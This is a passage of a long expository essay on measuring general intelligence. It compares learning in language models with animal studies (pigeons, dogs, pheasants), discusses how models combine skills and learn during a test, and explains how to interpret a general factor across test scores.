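Some critics think that no score of this kind could show general ability, because a released model's weights do not change. They say general intelligence means learning quickly from little experience, while a language model learns slowly in training and is then left with what they call frozen skills. For example, OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2, stopped learning once it was released, and players soon learned to beat it. The critics add that more training cannot fix this, since the world keeps changing and many jobs produce too little data to train on.

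A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. Garg's networks did not change after training, yet they worked out functions that were not in their training data. ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test, because a player can't do well by applying the same routine to every game. When Astra discovers the rules of a new game and uses them on the next level, it has learned something during the test, even though what it learned is stored in its notes rather than its weights. If the objection is that a model with fixed weights can't learn anything new after training, these results refute it.

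The objection is stronger when applied to learning over weeks or months. A new employee remembers last month's mistakes and gradually comes to do automatically what once took careful thought. A model that relies on notes has to reread them each time, and it loses whatever it didn't write down. Its input is also limited in size, and longer inputs take more computation to process. Success in a game that lasts a few hundred actions does not show that notes could replace experience in a job that lasts years.

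Researchers have also let models change their weights after ordinary training. Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, briefly trained a model on the handful of examples in each ARC puzzle before it answered, and used the changed weights only for that puzzle. This made the model up to six times as accurate as one with only ordinary fine-tuning, and brought a fairly small model to 53% on a public set of puzzles from the first version of ARC.

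It is harder for a model to retain what it learns. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training material from a passage of text and then update its weights. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, without access to the text, rose from about 33% to 47%. But as it learned from more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones, a long-standing problem in neural networks known as catastrophic forgetting. By contrast, the four monkeys that learned 72 pairs of objects still remembered most of them months later.

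The critics are therefore making two separate claims, that models do not retain what they learn in use and that they need too many examples to learn it. A system could update its weights every day and still learn very slowly, or learn a game in minutes and forget it when the session ends. An evaluator can measure learning speed by counting the examples a model needs to reach a set standard on a new task, and retention by testing it again a month later, after it has learned many other things, without giving it the examples again.

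## Testing whether separately learned skills combine

Composition is combining separately learned skills to do something that nobody trained as a whole. Suppose the dog that sits, stays and begs has also learned, in separate lessons, to run to a mat. Its owner now asks it to go to the mat and beg there for the first time. If the dog succeeds at the first attempt, a single stored trick can't explain it, because nobody has rewarded that sequence. But success doesn't prove that the dog understands how the two acts fit together, as an experiment with pigeons shows.

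### Pigeons and the toy banana

The experiment copied a famous one with chimpanzees. In 1917 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported hanging a banana out of reach in a room that held six chimpanzees and a wooden crate. All six jumped for the banana and failed. One of them then paced for several minutes, suddenly moved the crate to within half a metre of the spot below the banana, jumped from it and tore the banana down. Köhler attributed such solutions to insight, partly because they came suddenly and then ran smoothly to the end. But he knew little about what his chimpanzees had done with boxes before.

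In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) gave the same problem to pigeons, whose relevant experience they could control. Pigeons don't normally push objects towards targets or climb on objects to reach others, so a pigeon that did either in the test had probably learned it in the laboratory.

The trainers taught each bird two skills over the same period, in separate lessons. In one set of lessons, which never included the banana, the bird learned to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot at the base of the wall. The trainers first rewarded any push, then pecks at the spot, then looking at the spot and pushing the box towards it while a thin wire kept the box on course. Finally they removed the wire and moved the spot further away. Three of the birds took eight weeks, one week and four weeks to become proficient. Pushing earned nothing when the spot was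 absent, and the birds stopped pushing at those times.

In the other lessons, the trainers fixed the box in place under a toy banana, and the bird learned to climb onto the box and peck the banana. They also left the bird alone with the banana hanging out of reach until the bird stopped jumping or flying at it.

For the test, the experimenters hung the banana 41 cm above the floor near the edge of the chamber and put the box somewhere else. There was no green spot. The first three birds behaved similarly. Each stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, the bird began to push the box towards the banana, looking at the banana and correcting its course. It stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires* (Epstein, 1985) gives their times as 49, 67 and 101 seconds.

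Eleven birds took part, with different training.

| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Push to the spot; climb and peck; give up jumping | 4 | All solved the problem, three within two minutes and one after 24 minutes |
| Push to the spot; climb and peck; no training to give up jumping | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved the problem after about 7 |
| Push aimlessly; climb and peck; give up jumping | 2 | Both pushed the box around the chamber; one solved the problem after more than 14 minutes |
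| Climb and peck, but never push; give up jumping | 2 | Neither pushed the box |
| Peck, but never climb; give up jumping | 2 | Neither reached the banana in 10 minutes, though the box was already under it |

The slow bird in the first row had to work under 1,000 watts of extra lighting for filming. When the experimenters turned the lighting down after 20 minutes, it solved the problem in just under four more minutes.

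The comparison birds show how much depended on the form of each skill. Birds that had learned to push the box aimlessly could push, climb and peck, which are all the movements the solution requires, but they had not practised pushing towards something. One succeeded, but only by stopping in the right place after it had moved the box over much of the floor.

Epstein and colleagues explained the quick solutions without assuming that the birds foresaw them. A box and a banana some distance apart partly resembled both training situations, so the sight prompted two competing kinds of behaviour, which looked like confusion. The birds soon stopped reaching for the banana, because they had recently learned that reaching was useless when it hung too high. When a bird then turned to face the box, it saw something close to the scene in which pushing had earned food, and it began to push. Eventually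 its pushes put the box under the banana, which was its cue to climb and peck. Epstein and colleagues call this last link "automatic chaining", in which one act changes the scene and the new scene is the cue for another act.

The researchers acknowledged that this account does not fully explain why the birds pushed the box towards the banana, when they had only ever pushed it towards a green spot. In a small pilot study, two birds that had learned to push the box to the spot, but had never pecked the banana, did not push the box towards the banana. They began to do so after they had earned food by pecking the banana. It apparently became a target because it had been a source of food, not because it looked like the spot.

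Epstein then divided the solution into more pieces. In the 1985 experiment, one pigeon learned in separate lessons to push the box to the spot, climb onto the box, and peck a banana within its reach. It had never seen the box under the banana, so it had no cue to stop pushing there. It solved the problem in about 60 seconds, but clumsily. It got the box to the banana after 34 seconds, then pushed it back and forth for almost 18 more before climbing. On top, it faced away from the banana, made a preening movement, stumbled, and flapped its wings before turning round and pecking the banana. Epstein concluded that the bird had not climbed in order to peck.

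In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987), another pigeon had also learned to open a door, and the box was behind that door. This bird took 237 seconds. It kept pecking at the door after the door was open, and twice it climbed onto the box and stretched for the banana when the box was only halfway across the chamber. Epstein describes the test as his only attempt to get a pigeon to combine four skills. The two later performances fit his account better than the idea that the birds were following a plan, since a bird with a plan would have little reason to push the box past the banana or peck at an open door.

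### A box that no bird could stand on

If there is only one box, a bird that chains its responses and a bird that understands what the box is for will both push it under the banana. In *"Insight" in pigeons*, Cook and Fowler (2013) devised a test in which the two should behave differently.

Cook and Fowler began by repeating the original experiment with two birds. One solved the problem in 166 seconds at its first attempt. The other pushed the box all over the arena for 20 minutes, often close to the banana, without climbing onto it. The researchers then noticed that they had left out a step of Epstein's training, in which pushing was not rewarded if the target was absent. They added it and also made the birds wait two seconds for food after reaching the target. After six sessions with these small changes, the second bird, whose first attempt had looked senseless, solved the problem in 128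 seconds with what looked like insight. All its pushes brought the box closer to the banana.

The main experiment used two blue boxes of the same size. One had a flat top. The other had a funnel sticking up from the middle and blunt metal pegs around the edge, so that a pigeon could not stand on it. Each bird learned to push both blue boxes to a target, and learned to stand on a box of another colour to peck the banana. In the test, both blue boxes were the same distance from the banana. A bird that understood why it needed a box should have moved only the flat one.

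The bird that had succeeded at its first attempt in the earlier experiment pushed both boxes around and never reached the banana in two tests of about ten minutes. In the first test it moved the unusable box 138 cm and the usable one 108 cm. A new bird reached the banana in all three of its tests with two boxes, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds, but it moved both boxes each time. In the slowest test it moved the unusable box 302 cm and the usable one 183 cm. The bird could stand only on the usable box, so the fact that it ended up there proves little. When only the usable box was present, the same bird needed 24 seconds. It could tell the boxes apart, because it learned within one session to push only one of them for food. A third bird hardly touched either box and never solved the problem, but Cook and Fowler had not checked that it could solve it with one box.

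The evidence against understanding has two weaknesses. The trainers had never taught the birds to stand on either blue box, so at first the birds had to judge mainly by sight that the pegs would get in the way. Cook and Fowler expect that pigeons could learn to do this with suitable experience. The second box may also have distracted the birds, as a moving container distracted dogs in tests of object permanence. An experimenter could check this by giving the birds two usable boxes. If they wandered just as much, the wandering would be weak evidence of whether they understood what made a box usable.

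The birds that pushed a single box straight to the banana showed no sign of knowing what made a box suitable when they had a choice of boxes. Skills can therefore combine in new and useful ways without any understanding of why the combination works. This doesn't settle whether a performance is less intelligent if learned associations explain it. Success at a new combination rules out a single stored response, but not a chain of stored responses in which each act produces the cue for the next.

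These results come from very few birds. If only half of all pigeons with the full training could solve the problem, all four birds tested would still succeed one time in 16. The comparison groups provide even weaker evidence. If half of the birds with their training could solve the problem, both birds in a group of two would still fail one time in four. Cook and Fowler's replication makes luck a less likely explanation for the successes. But the experiments with three and four skills each used a single pigeon, so they show only that such combinations are possible.

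### Chaser's requests

The pigeons' skills combined because one act created the conditions for the next. A border collie called Chaser combined two skills within a single act. Pilley and Reid (2011), in *Border Collie Comprehends Object Names as Verbal Referents*, report that she had learned the names of 1,022 objects over three years. To test whether she treated a toy's name and the command as separate, they randomly paired the names of three toys with commands to pick up the toy, touch it with her paw or touch it with her nose. She carried out pairings she had not practised.

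There were nine possible requests, so a dog that guessed both the act and the toy would be right about one time in nine. A dog that had learned each phrase as a single sound would have no learned response to a new pairing. Chaser must have responded to the two parts of the request separately, though this need not involve grammar. If "paw" made her ready to use her paw and the toy's name drew her to that toy, she would respond correctly to any pairing.

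Her case also shows how combining skills reduces the amount an animal has to learn. She had to learn three acts and 1,022 names, or 1,025 things in all, but she could in principle respond to 3 × 1,022 = 3,066 requests.

### Too many combinations to practise

The saving grows quickly as a task draws on more skills. From n skills, it is possible to choose n(n − 1)/2 different pairs, so 1,000 skills give 499,500 pairs. The number of sets of four is

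(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997) / 24 = 41,417,124,750,

or about 41.4 billion. A learner that practised one set every second, day and night, would need more than 1,300 years to get through them. If the order of the skills matters and a skill can occur more than once, there are 1,000⁴, or a trillion, chains of four. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) puts this in general terms. The number of composite tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a general system cannot learn each one from scratch and has to build them from simpler tasks.

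This argument can show that a language model combines skills, but only if the evaluator samples combinations at random from a very large number. Half a million pairs may be too few, because the model's enormous training text may include most of the pairs that people find useful. For sets of four skills, suppose the training text contained examples of a billion different sets, about 2.4% of the total. A model that could manage only those sets would succeed on about 2.4% of a random sample. If it succeeded on 30%, most of its successes must have been on sets that were not in its training text.

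*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a language model can combine skills. The evaluator repeatedly picks k skills at random from a list and asks the model to write a text that uses them all. With k = 3, for example, the model might have to write a few sentences about gardening that contain a metaphor, an appeal to authority and a false dilemma. Yu and colleagues calculated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did well enough with k = 5 to suggest that it was combining skills in ways that were not in its training data. They took this as evidence against the view that such models are "stochastic parrots", which only repeat and rearrange patterns from their training text.

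Skill-Mix did not show how models learn to combine skills. To study this, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on texts that combined up to three skills, then tested them with up to five, in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* They also left some skills out of the fine-tuning. A model that gets better at combining those too has learned more than particular combinations. However, a writing task often has no single correct answer, and a model may produce a metaphor out of habit whether or not anyone asks for one. Later experiments have therefore mostly used tasks that a program can mark exactly.

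### When unreliable steps look like a failure to combine

A learner can be good at combining skills and still fail at most long tasks. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a ten-step task without error about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Accuracy on each step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
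|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Occasional slips would be enough to give a learner 95% on single steps and 36% on a task of 20 steps. The gap doesn't by itself show that the learner can do the steps separately but can't combine them, though an evaluator might read it that way.

To separate the two explanations, the evaluator can measure the accuracy of each step, multiply these accuracies and compare the product with the success rate on the whole task. If a dog obeys "sit", "stay" and "beg" 95% of the time each, it should complete all three in a row about 86% of the time. A dog that completes 84 sequences in 100 is combining the commands about as well as its reliability on each one allows, but a dog that completes only 20 has some problem beyond its errors on single commands.

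The prediction can be too low or too high if its assumptions fail. Slips may cluster, because a tired dog does everything badly, and success on whole sequences can then be higher than the product. A learner that notices and corrects its mistakes will also do better than predicted. But a step may be harder in the middle of a task than alone, as when a dog has to beg on a slippery mat instead of the kitchen floor. The evaluator should therefore measure each step under the conditions in which it occurs in the task.

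With a language model, the evaluator can also supply the correct result of each step before asking for the next. If the model then succeeds, its difficulty lies in producing the earlier results or carrying them forward, not in the later steps. Repeated attempts also help, because a model that fails 40% of the time because of random slips will get at least one of three attempts right about 94% of the time, while one that can't combine the steps will keep failing.

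Reading a model's failed attempts is the most direct check, and it can show that neither explanation is complete. In *OMEGA*, a benchmark of computer-generated mathematics problems, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how the model DeepSeek-R1 went wrong when finding the rank of a matrix, which takes a fairly fixed series of steps. Another model sorted each line of the working into calculation, guesswork or something else. As the matrices grew, calculation fell from about 65% of the working to less than 40%, and guesses about the answer replaced it. The remaining calculations were more often correct than those for small matrices. The model lost accuracy partly because it skipped steps, which a count of wrong answers would not have revealed.

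### Teaching models to combine functions

In the last two years researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills or only makes them better at what they can already do. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 invented functions that change a string of letters. One deletes any letter that repeats the one before it, so "aab" becomes "ab". Another puts each letter between angled quotation marks. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so a model could not have guessed what they did or seen them in pretraining.

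The experimenters first taught all 25 functions to the model Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time. Then they hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning, rewarding only a correct final answer. One version of the model practised single functions, and another practised pairs, in which the result of one function goes into the next. The order matters. On "aab", deleting and then adding the marks gives «a»«b», while adding the marks first gives «a»«a»«b». The test used functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning.

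The version that practised single functions got about 90% of them right, but less than 25% of pairs and almost no chains of three. Slips on individual functions cannot explain the drop, because at 90% per function it should have got 81% of pairs and 73% of chains of three. The version that practised pairs improved from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to about 15% on chains of four, though it had practised neither.

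Yuan and colleagues also used another language model to classify the errors on chains of three. Before the practice with pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the combination, for example by applying only one function, and more than 35% misread its structure. Afterwards, no answer ignored the combination, 28% were correct, and the most common error, at 55%, was a mistake inside a single function. A low score alone would therefore not show whether a model had failed to combine the functions or had combined them but made a mistake in one.

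Both the choice of problems and the use of reinforcement learning mattered. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model to imitate its own correct answers to the same pairs, it got 15% of new pairs and at most 2.6% of chains of three right. With reinforcement learning, it got 64% and 27% right.

On chains of five, the model trained with reinforcement learning led the model without it by about 4 percentage points with one attempt and about 25 with 1,024. Sceptics have argued that this training only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce occasionally, but if so, the gap should have narrowed with more attempts.

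Practice with these string functions also helped with arithmetic. In Countdown, the solver has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17% of problems with three numbers. With no further training on Countdown, it solved about 20% after practising single functions and 35% after also practising pairs. The model seems to have learned something about combining that applied to other skills, somewhat as Harlow's monkeys learned something that applied to new objects. But this helped only when the model already had the skills to combine, and a model that had practised pairs without ever learning the basics of Countdown failed completely.

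### Why other experiments found less

Sun and colleagues had found that skills combined much less well in mathematics. They used 1,000 problems to train a model, Qwen2.5 7B, on two skills separately, and then gave it problems that needed both. In one case, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial, and was then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training sometimes improved the separate skills a great deal. On one kind of geometry problem, accuracy rose by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%. But on most of the combined problems it rose by only a few points, and on the polynomial problem it didn't rise at all.

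Some of these failures may occur because the model is weak at the separate skills rather than at combining them. Its accuracy on one skill, matching patterns of letters, rose only from 6% to 22%, and it can hardly do much better on problems that depend on that skill.

The combined problems in *OMEGA* also require the solver to discover how the two skills fit together, whereas the questions in the string-function experiment state which functions to use and in what order. Someone who can divide whole numbers and find roots must still see that the factors of a polynomial play the same role as the factors of a number. Pairs of closely related skills gave the best results, with gains of 7.5 and 15 percentage points, but the gains shrank when the experimenters replaced one skill with a neighbouring one.

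Yuan and colleagues suggest that the difference also arises because the training in *OMEGA* never rewarded combining skills. Their own model also failed to combine functions when it had practised them only one at a time. *Select and Improve* (2026) complicates this explanation. Its model learned two kinds of calculation and then had reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five calculations together. The reinforcement learning helped a great deal if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples it had no effect, even though the model could do each calculation alone and the training rewarded combinations.

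The results may be compatible if reinforcement learning needs a few early successes to build on. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one will earn a reward on 83% of problems. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, that share falls to 0.8%, leaving almost nothing to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model sometimes got right by itself, whereas *Select and Improve* went straight to longer chains. Confirming this explanation would require an experiment that varies only the early success rate.

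Practice with short combinations also helps on ordinary mathematics problems. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) joined existing problems in pairs, so that a model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. They then tested models of four sizes on three-part problems.

| Size of model (parameters) | Training on single problems | Training that included pairs |
|---|---|---|
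| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These figures don't show how much of the gain came from combining skills better and how much from doing each part more reliably. To score 74% on three parts, a model would need to get each part right about 90% of the time. To score 46%, it would need about 77%. Separate scores for each part would distinguish the two sources of improvement.

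A model that progresses from two parts to three may also seem to be combining skills when it has only learned to keep going for longer. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tried to separate these two possibilities in Countdown by examining the structure of expressions as well as their length. Each bracketed part of an expression is a smaller task that the model could reuse. After reinforcement learning, models succeeded with more numbers than they had practised with and with structures they had not met. They learned balanced expressions such as (8 + 2) × (7 − 3) before deeply nested ones. They remained weak on expressions with most of the work on the right, such as 20 − (3 × (4 + 1)), even when the depth of nesting was the same, possibly because a model writes from left to right and has to write "20 −" before it has worked out the rest.

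### From parts to wholes and back

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared a model trained on single operations with one trained on whole sequences. A single operation might be to insert the number 4 at a given place in a list. A sequence might be to insert 4, delete the first item, insert 5 and give the final list. The model trained on sequences did well on both kinds of problem. The model trained on single operations improved on those but gained little on sequences, and even less when the sequence mixed insertions with deletions.

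The difference was greatest on tasks that split into branches the model must later combine. All the models were almost perfect on the separate operations, but the model trained only on those operations soon fell to nearly zero on the whole task as the problems grew. The model trained on whole tasks did much better, although it also declined sharply.

Both models had the same number of training steps, but a sequence contains several operations, so the model that practised sequences may also have had more practice at each operation. This extra practice could explain part of its advantage on mixed sequences, but it cannot explain the result with branches, because accuracy on the separate operations was already almost perfect there.

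He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on the chance of failure,

P(failure on the whole task) ≤ C × ε,

where ε is the error rate on single operations in training and C measures how well that training covered the situations that arise during the whole task. If the coverage is perfect, C equals the number of steps. For ten steps with a 5% error rate, the bound is 10 × 0.05 = 50%, a little above the 40% that follows from independent slips. If the whole task often leads to situations that were rare in training, C is larger and the bound guarantees less. A model that has only inserted numbers into tidy lists may do worse with the list that five earlier operations have left behind. Where branches meet, the model has to combine several earlier results, and the particular combination may also have been rare in training. While separate branches are still open, several operations may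 be ready at once, a choice that practice on single operations never presents. When such choices arise, the bound gives no guarantee, even for a model that makes no errors on single operations.

Arguing from success on whole tasks to success on single steps is simpler. If a mistake on the first step always spoils the final answer, a model that usually gets whole tasks right must usually get the first step right, so it will do well on single operations that resemble those first steps.

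A pilot study found the same asymmetry when a model called software tools to carry out a user's request. Practice on single-call requests did not carry over well to multi-call requests, while practice on multi-call requests helped with both. But practice with whole sequences brought only modest gains on tasks that required new skills, such as working in several dimensions or translating a story into a formal problem.

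## Looking for a common factor behind many test scores

The tests described so far examine one learner at a time, but a common factor appears only in the scores of a group. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, now called g, explained the pattern. If dogs that quickly find their way round a barrier are also good at following a pointing hand, dogs may have a g as well.

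### How to calculate a common factor

The calculation starts with a table of scores that has a row for each dog and a column for each test. The investigator rescales each column so that its average is 0 and its variance, the average squared distance from the average, is 1. To find the correlation between two tests, the investigator multiplies each dog's two rescaled scores together and averages the products over all the dogs. The correlation is 1 if every dog has the same rescaled score on both tests, and about 0 if a dog's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on the other.

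Next, the investigator finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from dog to dog, with squared weights that add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so the component's share of the total variance is its own variance divided by the number of tests.

Suppose there are three tests and each pair correlates at r. The best weights are equal, and the component's variance is 1 + 2r. Its share is therefore

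(1 + 2r) / 3.

With k tests instead of three, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The table shows both cases, along with the result of a related method, factor analysis.

| Correlation between each pair of tests | First component, three tests | First component, ten tests | Single factor, any number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 28% | 20% |
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 0% |

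The percentage of variance that one component explains means little unless the reader also knows how many tests there were and how strongly they correlated. With three tests, one component explains a third of the variance even when the tests are completely unrelated, and weak correlations are enough to raise that figure to 47%.

The last column differs because a principal component summarises all the variation in the scores, including luck and the peculiarities of each test, whereas factor analysis estimates only the variation that the tests share. Percentages from the two methods are not comparable, although researchers often compare them.

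When only 20 animals take a set of unrelated tests, the scores will still show some correlation by chance, which pushes the first component above its minimum. Investigators can check for this with parallel analysis. They shuffle each test's scores among the animals many times, recalculate the components each time, and keep an original component only if it is larger than shuffling usually produces.

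The pattern is well established in people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor's share at 40% to 50%. Those figures agree with the table's last column, where the factor's share equals the correlation.

### A general factor in dogs

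The best-known study of dogs, *A general intelligence factor in dogs* (Arden and Adams, 2016), tested 68 border collies. Nautilus' *Can Dogs Help Us Understand the Link Between Intelligence and Health* describes them as working sheepdogs from farms in Wales. The dogs had to get round a barrier in four layouts, follow a person's pointing, and tell a larger quantity from a smaller one.

Arden and Adams compared several statistical models of the results. The best was a hierarchy with one general factor above three narrower ones: the time taken on detours, the time taken over choices and the accuracy of those choices. Together the factors accounted for 68% of the variance in scores, but the general factor accounted for only 17%. The exact figures are worth checking against the one-page corrigendum that Arden and Adams published in the journal's next volume.

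If one factor accounts for 17% of the variance in each of two tests, and the tests have nothing else in common, their scores will have a correlation of 0.17. A dog that scores one standard deviation above average on the first test (better than about 84% of dogs) will on average score only 0.17 standard deviations above average on the second (better than about 57%). An owner would therefore learn very little about how well a collie follows pointing by timing how long it takes to get round a fence.

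The true figure for dogs in general could be higher. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, point out that Arden and Adams used only three tasks and one breed, which limits how much the dogs could differ, and that one of the tasks was unreliable. An unreliable test gives the same dog different scores on different days, and this weakens its correlation with everything else. The usual formula is

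observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

If two abilities correlate at 0.6 but each test has a reliability of 0.5, the scores will correlate at only 0.3.

Bognár and colleagues tested 129 dogs aged about 2½ to 14½ years. Of these, 59 were mixed-breed and the rest came from 33 breeds. The seven tasks included getting treats out of a toy, reaching food in a box whose opening moved, remembering for 30 seconds which of five pots held food, and learning to hold eye contact with the experimenter. In a "clicker game", the dog earned food by offering one new behaviour after another.

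The researchers dropped the pointing task because dogs' scores on it were not repeatable. They also removed measures of flexibility and of attention to a moving object, which had little connection with the rest. The first factor accounted for 30% of the variance in the remaining five measures. Removing tests that don't fit makes a factor look larger, and with those two measures included, the share would have been roughly 21% to 24%.

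The five measures formed two groups, which Bognár and colleagues called individual problem solving and learning. The groups correlated at 0.47. To test for a general factor above them, the researchers compared three models using the results of 72 dogs that had repeated the tests within six months. The model with two groups and a general factor above them fitted better than the model with two unrelated groups and the model with a single factor and no groups.

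This comparison shows that dogs that do well on one group of tasks tend to do well on the other, but it doesn't explain why. With only two groups, a general factor only restates the correlation between them. Three or more groups would provide a real test, because a single general factor would have to account for several correlations at once.

The checks on the factor itself are more impressive. A dog's factor score was very stable over six months, with a reliability of 0.91. In a group of only 22 dogs, scores remained fairly stable for up to two and a half years, but not beyond that. So a temporary mood or a bad day can't explain much of the factor. Age doesn't explain it either. Older dogs had lower scores, but removing the effect of age from every test reduced the factor's share only from 30% to 28%.

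Bognár and colleagues also compared the factor with tests they had not used to calculate it. In one, 59 of the dogs learned that a plate held food on one side of the experimenter and was empty on the other. Dogs with higher factor scores needed fewer trials to learn this (r = −0.42) and to relearn it when the sides were reversed (r = −0.34). The factor was therefore somewhat related to how fast a dog learned something new, although the first correlation accounts for only about 17% of the differences between dogs.

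Two other checks are harder to interpret. Dogs with higher scores were more active in an unfamiliar room and more interested in a new toy. The researchers expected this, because studies of many species have linked exploration with success in cognitive tests. But the same result would appear if the factor partly measured energy or boldness, which help a dog in most tests that involve searching for food. Owners also reported that high-scoring dogs were more excitable, more sociable and more highly trained, so the factor may partly reflect how much practice the dogs had working with people.

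### Pigeons and the choice of tests

In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) gave 22 pigeons up to four tasks on a touchscreen. The birds learned which food picture went with which animal picture, remembered a colour for up to eight seconds, and pecked a lit circle as quickly as they could. They also learned which of two colours earned food, and the experimenters then kept switching the rewarded colour.

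Flaim and Blaisdell expected all the scores to correlate positively, but they did not. Birds that learned the picture pairs quickly also tended to react quickly, and birds with good memories tended to cope well with the switches, but there was little connection between these two sets of skills. The analysis gave two components, which accounted for 36% and 32% of the variance.

When the researchers left out reaction time, all four remaining measures contributed positively to the first component, which accounted for 44% or 45% of the variance. They left it out because, in people, the time taken to decide is consistently related to g but the time taken to move is not, and the pigeons' task could not separate the two. The evidence for a pigeon g is still weak. The first component would account for at least 25% of the variance even if the four measures were unrelated, and two of them came from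 the same memory task. Learning the picture pairs, the only measure of its kind, contributed very little.

The switching task also shows that a test's name can be misleading. A bird's performance after the first two switches had almost no relation to its performance after the third, fourth and fifth, although scores on those last three were closely correlated. Early and later switches apparently measured different things, so a researcher who stopped after two would have recorded a different "flexibility" for the same birds. One possible reason is that some of the birds, like Harlow's monkeys, were learning how such problems work.

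*Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (van Horik, Langley and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence that the choice of tests matters. The researchers reared pheasants in identical conditions and gave 31 of them nine tasks. Across all nine tasks, no factor was larger than shuffled scores would produce. They then tried every possible set of six tasks, and 14 of the 84 sets gave a significant factor, which explained 28% to 35% of the variance.

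Those figures resemble the ones other researchers have offered as evidence of g in animals. A researcher who happened to choose one of the 14 sets could have reported a general factor in pheasants, while any of the other 70 could have led them to deny it. Chance alone would produce about four positive results in 84 at the usual significance threshold, so there was probably some real connection among certain tasks. But any two sets share at least three tasks, so the 14 results do not independently confirm each other.

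### Food, motivation and associative learning

Tests for animals share features unrelated to general ability. As Scientific American noted, all of Arden and Adams's tests involved getting a treat. Dogs that care more about food may run faster round the barrier and watch the pointing hand more closely, so appetite would make the scores correlate.

An investigator can check this by measuring keenness separately and calculating how strongly two tests would correlate among equally keen dogs:

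(r₁₂ − r₁ₖ × r₂ₖ) / √[(1 − r₁ₖ²)(1 − r₂ₖ²)],

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests and r₁ₖ and r₂ₖ are their correlations with keenness. If two tests correlate at 0.4, and each correlates at 0.6 with keenness, the result is 0.04 / 0.64, or about 0.06. Nearly all the apparent common factor would have been keenness.

Scores may also correlate because every test requires associative learning, the gradual linking of a signal or an act with food. In *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022) tested 38 wild southern pied babblers, a South African bird. The birds had to learn which of two shades marked a well with a mealworm, learn the opposite rule the next day, and go round a transparent barrier, instead of pecking at it, to reach a mealworm. One factor explained 59.5% of the variation in their scores.

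In all three tasks, the score was the number of trials a bird needed to get six right in a row. A bird that quickly noticed which acts brought food would do well on all of them, including the barrier task, where pecking at the plastic brought nothing. Soravia and colleagues acknowledge that differences in associative learning alone could produce a common factor, so they call it "general cognitive performance" rather than intelligence. They also recorded each bird's weight, its success at foraging and how readily it approached the apparatus, to allow for motivation.

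This objection matters a great deal for the dog that sits, stays and begs. Suppose some dogs form associations faster than others. After a month of lessons, the fast learners will be better at all three commands, and an investigator who tests many dogs will find a strong common factor. But each dog may have three separate tricks, because the factor would reflect how fast the dogs learn rather than a single ability they use whenever they obey.

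Researchers can test these explanations by giving animals varied versions of the same task. If a stable talent for learning associations, or a stable appetite for mealworms, determined a bird's scores, the same birds should do well on every version. Van Horik and colleagues gave their pheasants two colour-learning tasks that differed only in the colours, green and blue in one and yellow and pink in the other. They found relatively little consistency in the birds' performance across the two.

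This is evidence that neither associative learning nor motivation had a strong and steady influence on these pheasants, but it also weakens the case against a general factor. If two versions of one task give different rankings, the scores are very noisy, and a modest general factor could easily go unnoticed. An investigator should therefore start by giving two versions of each task. Correlations between different tasks are good evidence about whether the animals have a general ability only if the versions agree.

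### Thomson's sampling argument

Test scores can show a strong common factor even when the animals have no general ability, the tests are reliable and motivation has been ruled out as the cause. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed this in his 1916 paper *A hierarchy without a general factor*. Dhar and colleagues, who doubt that intelligence is a real capacity behind test scores, cite the paper.

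Suppose dogs' test performance depends on 100 small habits, such as looking up when a stranger calls, pushing at a lid with the nose, or waiting while someone holds the collar. The habits are independent, so having one doesn't make a dog more or less likely to have another. Each test depends on 50 of the habits, chosen at random, and a dog's score is the number of those 50 it has.

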